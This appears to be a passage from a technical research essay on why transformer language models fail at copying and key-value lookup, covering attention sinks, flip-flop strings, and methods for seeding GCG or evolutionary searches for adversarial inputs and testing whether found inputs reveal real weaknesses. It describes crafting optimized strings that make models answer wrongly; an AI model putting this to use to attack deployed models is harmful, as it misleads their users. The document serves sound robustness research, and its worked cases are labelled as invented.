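The model that Jelassi and colleagues tested with duplicates used Hard-ALiBi. Here, the Hard-ALiBi model copies random letters perfectly but fails on most strings with long blocks, as expected of a model that matches short runs of letters. The RoPE figure for a single letter is unreliable because the three training runs gave very different results.

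The scheme in the last row rotates the vectors that a head returns, but not its queries or keys. When a head attends to the start of the source or of the copy, the rotation of the result shows how far away that start is. Four heads each measure this distance as a remainder, after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13 respectively. The 17th letter, for example, has the remainders 2, 3, 6 and 4. The next position with the same four remainders is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 letters later.

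That number provides a test of whether the model uses these remainders. The model copied nearly all strings of up to 5,000 letters, two and a half times the training length. At 5,008 letters, its accuracy was below 1 percent on random letters and 25 percent on blocks. A control model with the same rotations on queries and keys copied no string of 2,000 letters exactly. On single-letter strings, the control got every letter right but never predicted the end. The two models were the same size and the control trained for longer, so the ability to stop depended on how position entered the model.

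### Long runs that look like the start of a text

Some models fail differently on long runs of repeated text. Asked to keep repeating "poem", LLaMA-1 drifted to "poetry" and "rhymes" in one case and to a passage about the 19th-century United States in another. Yona and colleagues explain this in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*.

Language models usually give the first token of a text a large share of their attention, whatever that token is. This token is called an attention sink, and it seems to provide a harmless target for heads when there is nothing to retrieve. In LLaMA-2, the sink arises in two steps. Heads in the first attention layer attend mainly to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends to itself, which marks it. A few neurons in a later layer respond to this mark by making the token's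 vector very large, which draws attention in subsequent layers.

A long run of one token can trigger the same steps because attention is a weighted average. Suppose that 20 tokens come before the run and that each gets five times as much attention as one repeated token. Together they get 50 percent of the attention after 100 repetitions, 9 percent after 1,000 and 2.4 percent after 4,000. The repeated tokens get the rest. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the run grows, the last token's vector approaches the one it would have if it were the only token in the text, and therefore the first.

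They found that the sink appeared after about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Switching off the responsible neurons shrank the vectors for both the first token and the repeated ones, so the same neurons produce both effects. They also wrote a patch that holds one neuron at its normal level everywhere except at the first token. It stopped the drift in their examples and changed scores on five general benchmarks by less than two points. They didn't measure how often the patched model repeats a word correctly.

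This mechanism doesn't explain every failure on repeated text. Some tokens, including "bit" and "dust", never became sinks in LLaMA-2 however often they occurred. The behavior of the first attention layer was also specific to that model. The symptom also differs from an overrun, in which the model keeps writing the right letter. OpenAI's tokenizer turns 300 `b`s into 75 tokens. If Qwen's tokenizer does about the same, Qwen3.5 failed after far fewer repetitions than any of the four models needed to form a sink.

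### Flip-flop strings

For lookup, the simplest hard inputs are the flip-flop strings of Liu, Ash and colleagues, in which a read must return the bit most recently written. With `w` for write, `i` for ignore and `r` for read, a string looks like this:

`w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 i 1 r`

The correct next token is `0`. The transformers made sporadic errors when instructions to ignore were unusually common or rare. Liu and colleagues call these errors a long tail because more training made them rarer but did not reliably remove them.

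They proposed two causes: attention is diluted in long inputs, and the head's preference for certain positions can outweigh its preference for the right kind of instruction. To see how the two combine, suppose a head gives every `w` a bonus of 10 and subtracts a fixed penalty for each instruction between that `w` and the end.

| Penalty per instruction | Newest write's share of attention when every instruction is a write | Farthest write that outweighs all the ignored instructions after it |
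|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 77 instructions back |
| 2 | 86% | 5 instructions back |

With the small penalty, the head can reach far back but can't tell the newest write from older ones. With the large penalty, it finds the newest write among many but loses it after a short gap. A head trained on strings with moderate gaps can settle on a value in between and fail at both extremes, which is where Liu and colleagues found errors. (A larger bonus would help, and a real model can combine several heads, so the numbers only illustrate the conflict.)

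In 2025, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues tested these explanations with a mechanism called threshold relative attention. Before the softmax, it removes every position whose match with the query falls below a threshold, so irrelevant tokens get no weight. It measures distance by counting only the remaining positions. In a flip-flop string, the ignored instructions would drop out and the newest write would always be the nearest position left. A penalty of 5 would then give that write more than 99 percent of the attention, however long the gap. The mechanism substantially improved small transformers' performance on inputs longer than those in training. Because it addresses both explanations at once, this result supports them as a pair.

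### Whether length or competition causes lookup errors

Many lookup tests lengthen the input and add competing matches at the same time. In one, Jelassi and colleagues asked models for a number from phone books of various sizes. A book with more entries is longer and also has more names that could be confused, so if accuracy falls as the book grows, either could be the cause.

The arithmetic of attention suggests that a competing match with a high score should matter more than unrelated tokens. If the right position scores 10 and 1,000 others score 0, the right position gets 96 percent of the attention. Adding a single competitor that also scores 10 cuts that share to about half. Without the competitor, it would take roughly 22,000 unrelated tokens scoring 0 to reduce the share to half.

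Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. In Chattaraj and Raj's streams of updates, accuracy was much lower for the latest value of a key than for the first, although the latest was nearer to the question. If distance alone caused the errors, accuracy would have been higher for the latest value. The most direct evidence is the renaming test in *When Context Changes*, which turned failures into successes by removing the competition while leaving every value in place. However, the test covers only 120 selected failures in one model and doesn't show what share of all lookup errors competition causes.

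Copying follows the same pattern. Models copied 3,000 random letters almost perfectly but failed on 1,000-symbol strings with many near-identical blocks. Length has separate effects. Flip-flop errors appear when a long gap separates a write from the next read, even though the ignored instructions in between aren't valid answers. Positional mechanisms can also break down at lengths beyond those used in training, as they did in the small copying models. Overall, competition seems to cause most errors at familiar lengths, and unfamiliar lengths add more.

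For the running example, four versions of each list can separate the effects of length and competition. The list is either short or padded with filler before the final `C`, and one distractor key either resembles `C` or doesn't. The cause is competition if only the similar key lowers the margin, and length if only the filler does. If the two together lower it by more than the sum of their separate effects, a search should change both.

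### Seeding a search

These results suggest a set of edits to put into the first population of an evolutionary search, or to use as starting points for GCG:

- **Duplicate passages.** Copy a run of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens to another place in the source string and make sure that a different token follows it there.
- **Long runs.** Insert 50 to 5,000 repetitions of one token, and vary the token, because not all of them have the same effect.
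- **Near-identical keys.** Use pairs such as " clock" and " clocks", which are different keys to a reader but may have similar embeddings.
- **Long gaps.** Put filler without keys or values between the list and the query.
- **Old values.** Assign a key several values in succession, but only if the prompt says which one counts.

The same edits provide a baseline for the search. Before running it, a researcher can write 1,000 inputs of each kind, measure how often the model fails on them, and then give the search the same number of model runs. If the model already fails on one in five lists that contain both a singular key and its plural, a search that reaches the same failure rate by finding such lists has added nothing. To improve on the baseline, it would have to find errors more often, find them in shorter inputs, or find a different kind of error.

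A search can look for other kinds of error by ruling out the known ones. For copying, it can count at each step how many of the last tokens in the copy also occur together elsewhere in the source with a different continuation. In `k a b m a b t`, the count after `k a b` is two, because `a b` also occurs before `t`. The search can reject any string in which the count exceeds one. An error where the count is zero can't come from an ambiguous exact match, since the last token alone determines the correct next token, but it could still come from a match between similar tokens.

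### Telling a new failure from a known one

Some failures will resemble a known family without belonging to it. For example, a string may contain a duplicate passage but fail for an unrelated reason. One can test this by removing the suspected cause and keeping everything else the same, including the length.

| Suspected cause | Change | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate passage | Alter the other occurrence so that it no longer matches | The copy is correct. Before the change, the wrong token was the one after the other occurrence |
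| Long run of one token | Replace it with varied tokens | The copy is correct and ends in the right place |
| Similar key | Replace the rival key with an unrelated noun | The model returns the right value instead of the rival's |
| Old value | Rename the key in the earlier assignments | The model returns the current value |
| Long gap | Move the filler from after the list to before it | The model returns the right value |

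Each change needs a control, because many errors have a margin just below zero and almost any edit could reverse them. The researcher can make the same number of random edits elsewhere in the input. If altering the duplicate fixes 80 percent of the failures and random edits fix 15 percent, the duplicate was the main cause, but if the figures are 40 and 35 percent, it probably wasn't.

The 80 lists from the previous section, in which " clock" makes the model return `9`, would be a promising case because they are short and have no repeated keys, and " clock" need not resemble the correct key in spelling or meaning. If replacing " clock" with other nouns restores the right answer far more often than changing another key does, then " clock" competes with the correct key in a way nobody would have predicted from the text.

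## Testing whether a found input reveals a real weakness

The lists with " clock" are easy to take seriously because they contain only common nouns and numbers. A search over the full vocabulary often finds stranger inputs. Given 20 positions to fill, GCG may return code fragments, rare surnames and stray punctuation that make the model answer `9` instead of `3`. Such an error may have nothing to do with the lists people write.

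Most of the evidence on such strings comes from studies of prompts optimized to make a model write a chosen text or answer a set of questions. None of these studies tested copying or key-value lookup, and most searched for prompts that achieve these goals rather than prompts that cause errors. Their results are evidence about how models process optimized text in general.

### The case for dismissing strange inputs

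Training corrects a model's errors only on text like the training data. The model still gives an answer on very different text, but an error there may be an accident of how the weights turned out, one that no ordinary input would trigger.

Optimized prompts look very different from ordinary text. Melamed and colleagues optimized prompts for 17 open models of up to three billion parameters, and for a small model trained on children's stories. Token frequencies were more even in the optimized prompts than in natural text, which uses a few common words very often. On a scale where 1 means all tokens are equally frequent, the optimized prompts for Pythia-1.4B scored 0.93, and the natural prompts they imitated scored 0.80.

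The difference also shows inside the models. A linear classifier using a few components of the last token's vector could tell optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, but it did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from each other. Oddly, it did no better at telling natural prompts from random ones, although random tokens should be the easiest case for a detector of strange text.

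Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found a similar separation in two smaller models. They had the models retrieve facts with human-written prompts, optimized tokens and optimized vectors, and compared which internal units became active. On a 100-point scale, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. A model can evidently reach an answer through unusual internal activity, and an error that arises this way need not occur with ordinary prompts.

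Optimized prompts are also fragile. Cherepanova and Zou took 20-token prompts that made a chat model write a given sentence, and edited them at random. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70 percent of them, and changing two or more broke over 90 percent. Removing all the punctuation broke 97 percent. If a weakness disappears after such small edits, few users will encounter it.

A theory from image recognition suggests how an error could depend on so many details at once. Neural networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. If feature $i$ is active with strength $\delta_i$ and overlaps with a target feature by $\epsilon_i$, the target receives a false signal of

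$$\sum_i \delta_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

On ordinary inputs, the interference terms are few or mostly cancel, but an optimizer can find inputs where they add up. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained toy models to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. In general, the more superposition a model had, the more easily small, optimized changes to its input disrupted it. Training on these altered inputs reduced superposition. Their evidence from a real image classifier is indirect, because nobody can measure superposition there exactly.

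Suppose the margin in a lookup is 3 and each of 20 filler tokens moves it up or down by 0.16. An error requires all 20 to move it down, which happens about once in a million strings if the directions are random. An optimizer that chooses the tokens one at a time can get all 20 to move it down. The error then comes from the model's real weights, but not from any single fault that a researcher could name or repair.

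### The case for taking them seriously

An optimizer can only use what the model already computes. If it finds tokens that make a lookup head attend to the wrong key, it has found a flaw in how that head matches keys, and the same flaw may affect ordinary keys. Kervadec and colleagues ran their prompt search on three untrained copies of one model, and the resulting token prompts had zero accuracy in nearly all cases, so the search evidently relies on something the model learned.

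On this view, the input looks strange because of the search, not because of the weakness. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish. A search that doesn't favor readable text will usually end in gibberish, even if a readable string would have the same effect.

*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by searching for questions that would lead a one-billion-parameter model to a given answer. Across 371 answers, plain GCG often found strings that made the answer more probable than the real question did, but the strings were far from fluent. The researchers then used a Metropolis–Hastings walk that also accounted for the question's own probability. This walk produced the most fluent questions of the methods compared, and the answers were only slightly less probable after these questions than after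 the real ones.

The best-known argument for this view also comes from image recognition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a random class for each training image, changed the pixels imperceptibly until a classifier assigned the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these apparently mislabelled images correctly classified 63.3 percent of ordinary test images, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

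In a harder version, every dog image was labeled as a cat, every cat image as some other fixed class, and so on. A model that relied on the visible content would learn the wrong labels, but accuracy on ordinary images was still 43.7 percent. The imperceptible changes must therefore contain patterns that also help classify real photographs.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that other researchers replicated and extended these results. How to interpret them is less settled. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a pattern should count as truly useful only if it helps under several ways of training. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed misleading images that contain no such useful patterns. Misleading inputs therefore exist both with and without useful patterns, at least for images.

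Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the closest equivalent for language in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They used a gradient search on two models to turn short passages into garbled strings that the models could still translate back. They then asked five other models questions about the content. One set of passages described invented entities, so the models had to find the answers in the context.

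| Version of the passage | Invented entities | Simple arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 98% | 88% |
| Words shuffled, with extra symbols inserted | 54% | 27% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |

The shuffled version is a good control because it contains all the original words. The garbled strings did much better than the shuffled version, so the search must have added or preserved something besides keywords. Models that took no part in the search could use it. However, the strings kept many of the original words, and results were much worse when the researchers excluded those words.

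Fragility is also weaker evidence than it looks. Cherepanova and Zou counted a prompt as broken unless the model still wrote the whole target sentence, which is much stricter than requiring a single wrong value. Natural prompts can be fragile too. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) removed the tokens that Pythia-6.9B didn't need from optimized and natural prompts, then shuffled the rest. For both kinds of prompt, the model's continuations had almost nothing in common with the originals. The internal signature has a similar problem, because when Melamed and colleagues switched off the components that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt, this harmed the natural prompts about as much as the optimized ones.

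The general evidence can't settle which view applies to a given string. The researcher has to test the string itself.

### Finding the essential tokens

The first test is to revert the optimizer's changes and see which ones are necessary for the error. A simple version tries reverting each changed token in turn, keeps one reversion that preserves the error, and starts again from the new string. For 20 changes, this takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 runs. Restoring the original tokens is better than deleting the new ones, because deletion shifts everything after it, which may itself cause or remove an error.

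Delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink inputs that crash software, is faster when only a few changes matter. It splits the changes into two halves and tests whether either half alone causes the error. If neither does, it splits the changes into smaller groups and tries undoing one group at a time. It stops when undoing any single remaining change would remove the error, and the remaining set is called 1-minimal.

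Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, used this method to shorten a worked example in a prompt without changing six models' answers. They removed 65 percent of the characters on average, with a range of 38 to 87 percent across runs. They also reran every successful reduction and rejected it if the output changed, a precaution that a search for errors needs too.

A 1-minimal set may not be the only one. If an error needs " watch" and either of two other tokens, different runs can return different pairs, so it helps to repeat the reduction in several random orders. The set may also be large. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 73 percent of their ten-token optimized prompts, but the shortened prompts lost only 2.6 tokens on average. Inputs that cause lookup errors may shrink further, because a lookup error needs only one wrong token, while their prompts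 had to produce a continuation of about eight.

The size of the 1-minimal set helps show whether an error comes from a few large effects or many small ones. In the earlier example, 20 tokens each lower the margin by 0.16, leaving it at −0.2. Reverting one token raises the margin to −0.04, which is still an error, and reverting a second raises it to 0.12, which removes the error. The 1-minimal set therefore contains 19 tokens. If two tokens had lowered the margin by 1.6 each and the other 18 had no effect, the set would contain only those two.

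### Replacing the rest with ordinary text

Reverting the unnecessary tokens leaves the essential ones in one ordinary text. The next test inserts the essential tokens into many other ordinary texts, such as 200 sentences of similar length that are unrelated to the keys. If the error persists in most of them, it doesn't depend on unusual surrounding text.

The essential tokens also need to be tested with replacements. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens in place of each token that had survived their reduction. For half of the tokens, at most 15 replacements left the continuation unchanged. Other tokens had hundreds of unrelated replacements that left it unchanged. These tokens may be essential only because some token has to fill the position, so the researcher can replace them with ordinary words.

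If the error disappears in this test, the model may still have the weakness, because ordinary text may reduce the effect without removing its cause. The margin is therefore worth recording along with the answer. If the two essential tokens lower the margin from 4 to 0.5 in ordinary text, the model still answers correctly, but it might fail on a list that is slightly harder for other reasons.

### Comparing neighbours with equally strange controls

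A model may fail on a found string just because the text is strange, whatever tokens it contains. To test this, the researcher can make a few hundred variants of the string by randomly replacing several tokens while keeping the essential ones, then measure how often the model fails. The researcher then makes the same edits to control strings and compares the failure rates. If the model fails on 70 percent of the variants but only 2 percent of the controls, strangeness alone isn't the cause.

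A good control is a string that the same search optimized for an unrelated goal, such as making the model write a particular sentence about football. It should have the same length and a similar number of rare tokens. Random tokens are not quite a fair control, because Cherepanova and Zou found that their optimized prompts were as improbable as random strings but had slightly more regular token sequences and formed a separate cluster in the model's internal vectors.

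The comparison is unfair if the model only just fails on the found string. A search that stops as soon as the margin is negative returns strings whose neighbours mostly have positive margins. Either continuing the search until the wrong answer leads by about 2 or comparing the average change in margin instead of the error rate fixes this.

A high failure rate among neighbours shows that the error affects many strings, but those strings could all be gibberish that doesn't occur in ordinary text.

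### Trying other prompts, training seeds and models

After testing the string with reworded instructions, the researcher can try it on versions of the model trained from different random starting weights. An error that appears in several versions is more likely to come from the architecture or the training data.

A string that transfers to other models may still not reveal a weakness that users would encounter. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) found that unintelligible prompts optimized for one model also work on others. The garbled passages of Duan and colleagues also transferred. Many models are trained on similar web text, so they may respond similarly even to inputs that no user would write.

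Lack of transfer is even weaker evidence, because readable prompts often fail to transfer too. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that system prompts optimized for one model lowered accuracy by 1.4 percent on average when given to ten others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts optimized for one model improved another's play in 31 of 49 pairs and made it worse in 16. These failures don't mean that the original improvements were unreal.

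A weakness can be specific to one model and still affect its users. The two chat versions of Llama 2 share only about a third of their glitch tokens, but each model mishandles its own. Testing only a few training seeds can also mislead. If half of all seeds produce a weakness, a researcher who tests two other seeds has a 25% chance of not finding it in either.

### Three causes of the same wrong answer

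A model can return `9` instead of `3` because it represents one of the tokens badly, because a head attends to the wrong place, or because other components override a correct retrieval. In ordinary text, a badly represented token causes errors only where it occurs, while a flaw in how a head matches keys can affect keys the search never tried.

The test is to restore the lookup head's attention to `3`. The researcher measures that attention in a nearly identical list that the model gets right, then sets it to the same level in the failing list.

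| Cause | Attention to `3` | After restoring attention | Result that marks the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly represented token | Often too low if the token is a key, but can be normal if it is the value | Usually right for a key, still wrong for the value | The model also fails to repeat the token, and splitting it into ordinary tokens removes the error |
| Attention sent to the wrong place | Too low | Right | The model repeats every token in the list correctly |
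| Correct retrieval overruled | Normal | Still wrong | The head still favours `3`, and removing other components' contributions restores it |

The table shows why restoring attention isn't enough on its own. A badly represented key can attract too much attention, and correcting the attention then repairs the answer even though the token's representation caused the error. The repetition and splitting tests should come first.

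Restoring attention beyond its normal level can also mislead. Suppose the head adds 5 to the margin for each unit of attention on `3`, and the other components subtract 4. With a normal attention weight of 0.74, the margin is 3.7 − 4 = −0.3, so the model answers incorrectly even though the head retrieved the right token. Forcing the weight to 1 raises the margin to 5 − 4 = 1 and produces the right answer, which would wrongly suggest that attention was the problem.

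The researcher can then check whether the same head fails in natural errors, for which the baseline lists with near-identical keys are a good source. If the head favours the wrong value in both the found input and the natural errors, and patching it repairs both, the errors probably have a common cause. Most answers pass through the same few late heads, so any two errors are likely to share some similarity. As a control, the comparison should include natural errors of another kind, such as those caused by long gaps. If a different head fails in the natural errors, the weakness may still be real, since a model may have several heads with the same flaw.

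### Predicting errors in ordinary text

The most convincing test is to state a rule for when the model fails and use it to find new errors. The rule has to be specific enough to pick out inputs before the model sees them. For example, "the model confuses two keys that end in the same word if their first words are similar" predicts errors on normal lists, while "the model fails on strange strings" does not.

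The researcher writes or collects ordinary inputs that fit the proposed rule for when the model fails, along with controls that differ only in the feature the rule mentions. If the model fails far more often on the first group, the found input has revealed a weakness that also affects ordinary text, though the test doesn't show how common the errors are. If the model fails equally often on both groups, the rule is wrong, but a better rule may still describe a real weakness.

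### An invented case that passes

All the numbers in this case are made up for illustration. A business directory gives each service a one-digit extension, and the model has to return the extension for clock repair:

`bakery 2 clock repair 3 [20 tokens] 9 florist 1 clock repair`

The bracket starts as an ordinary description of a shop, ending in " bicycle hire". GCG is allowed to change all 20 tokens. It returns a jumble of markup and surnames ending in " watch repair", and the model now outputs `9`.

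| Text in the bracket | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | 4.0 | `3` |
| Optimized string | −1.2 | `9` |
| Original description, ending in " watch repair" | −0.9 | `9` |
| Original description, ending in " bicycle repair" | 2.1 | `3` |
| Original description, ending in " watch hire" | 3.4 | `3` |
| " watch repair" alone | −0.7 | `9` |

Eighteen of the changes were unnecessary. Without them, the input is an ordinary directory with two similar but distinct services. An induction head that matches only " repair" finds two candidates, `3` and `9`. To choose between them, the model must also distinguish " clock" from " watch".

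The error also occurs with 148 of 200 other shop descriptions that end in " watch repair". When the researcher keeps those two words and randomly replaces five of the other 18 tokens in the optimized string, the model fails on 355 of 500 variants. As a control, the researcher takes 50 strings that GCG optimized for an unrelated goal and makes ten random variants of each. The model fails on only 5 of these 500. The original string causes the error under four of five wordings and in models trained from three of four seeds. A model from another company answers correctly, but this is weak evidence about whether the weakness is real.

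The model can repeat " watch" and " clock", so neither is a glitch token. One head gives `9` 61 percent of its attention and `3` 22 percent. `3` gets 74 percent when " shoe repair" is in the bracket. Restoring the head's attention to `3` to that level corrects 43 of 50 failing lists, while giving the extra attention to `2` instead corrects three lists. The same head also gives more attention to the wrong value in 33 of 40 errors from the baseline lists with singular and plural keys.

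The researcher predicts that the model will also confuse other keys that share a last word and have first words with similar meanings, such as " car hire" and " van hire". In 400 new directories with such pairs, the model returns the wrong extension 88 times (22 percent). In 400 matching directories with pairs like " car hire" and " tent hire", it does so 6 times. The search has found a kind of near-duplicate key that a program comparing spellings would have missed.

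### An invented case that fails

Another run starts from a different description with a margin of 3 and ends with a margin of −0.2. The error remains after reverting any one token but not after reverting any two, so the 1-minimal set has 19 tokens. This leaves almost nothing to replace with ordinary text.

When the researcher replaces five tokens at random, 6 of 500 variants fail, about the same rate as for the controls. The error appears under one of five wordings and in none of the other training seeds. The lookup head gives `3` 72 percent of its attention, about two points below normal, and restoring those two points changes nothing. Logit attribution shows that the push towards `9` comes from dozens of components, none of which adds more than 0.2. The head therefore retrieves the correct value, but other components together outweigh it. No single component is responsible, and there is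 no rule for predicting another error.

The researcher can record this as a reproducible error with no known connection to ordinary text. The error still matters if somebody could submit the string on purpose. Its fragility shouldn't count as evidence that lookup is sound, since the search stopped at a margin of −0.2, where almost any error would look fragile. Continuing the search until the wrong answer leads by 2, then repeating the tests, would show whether a similar string causes a more stable error.
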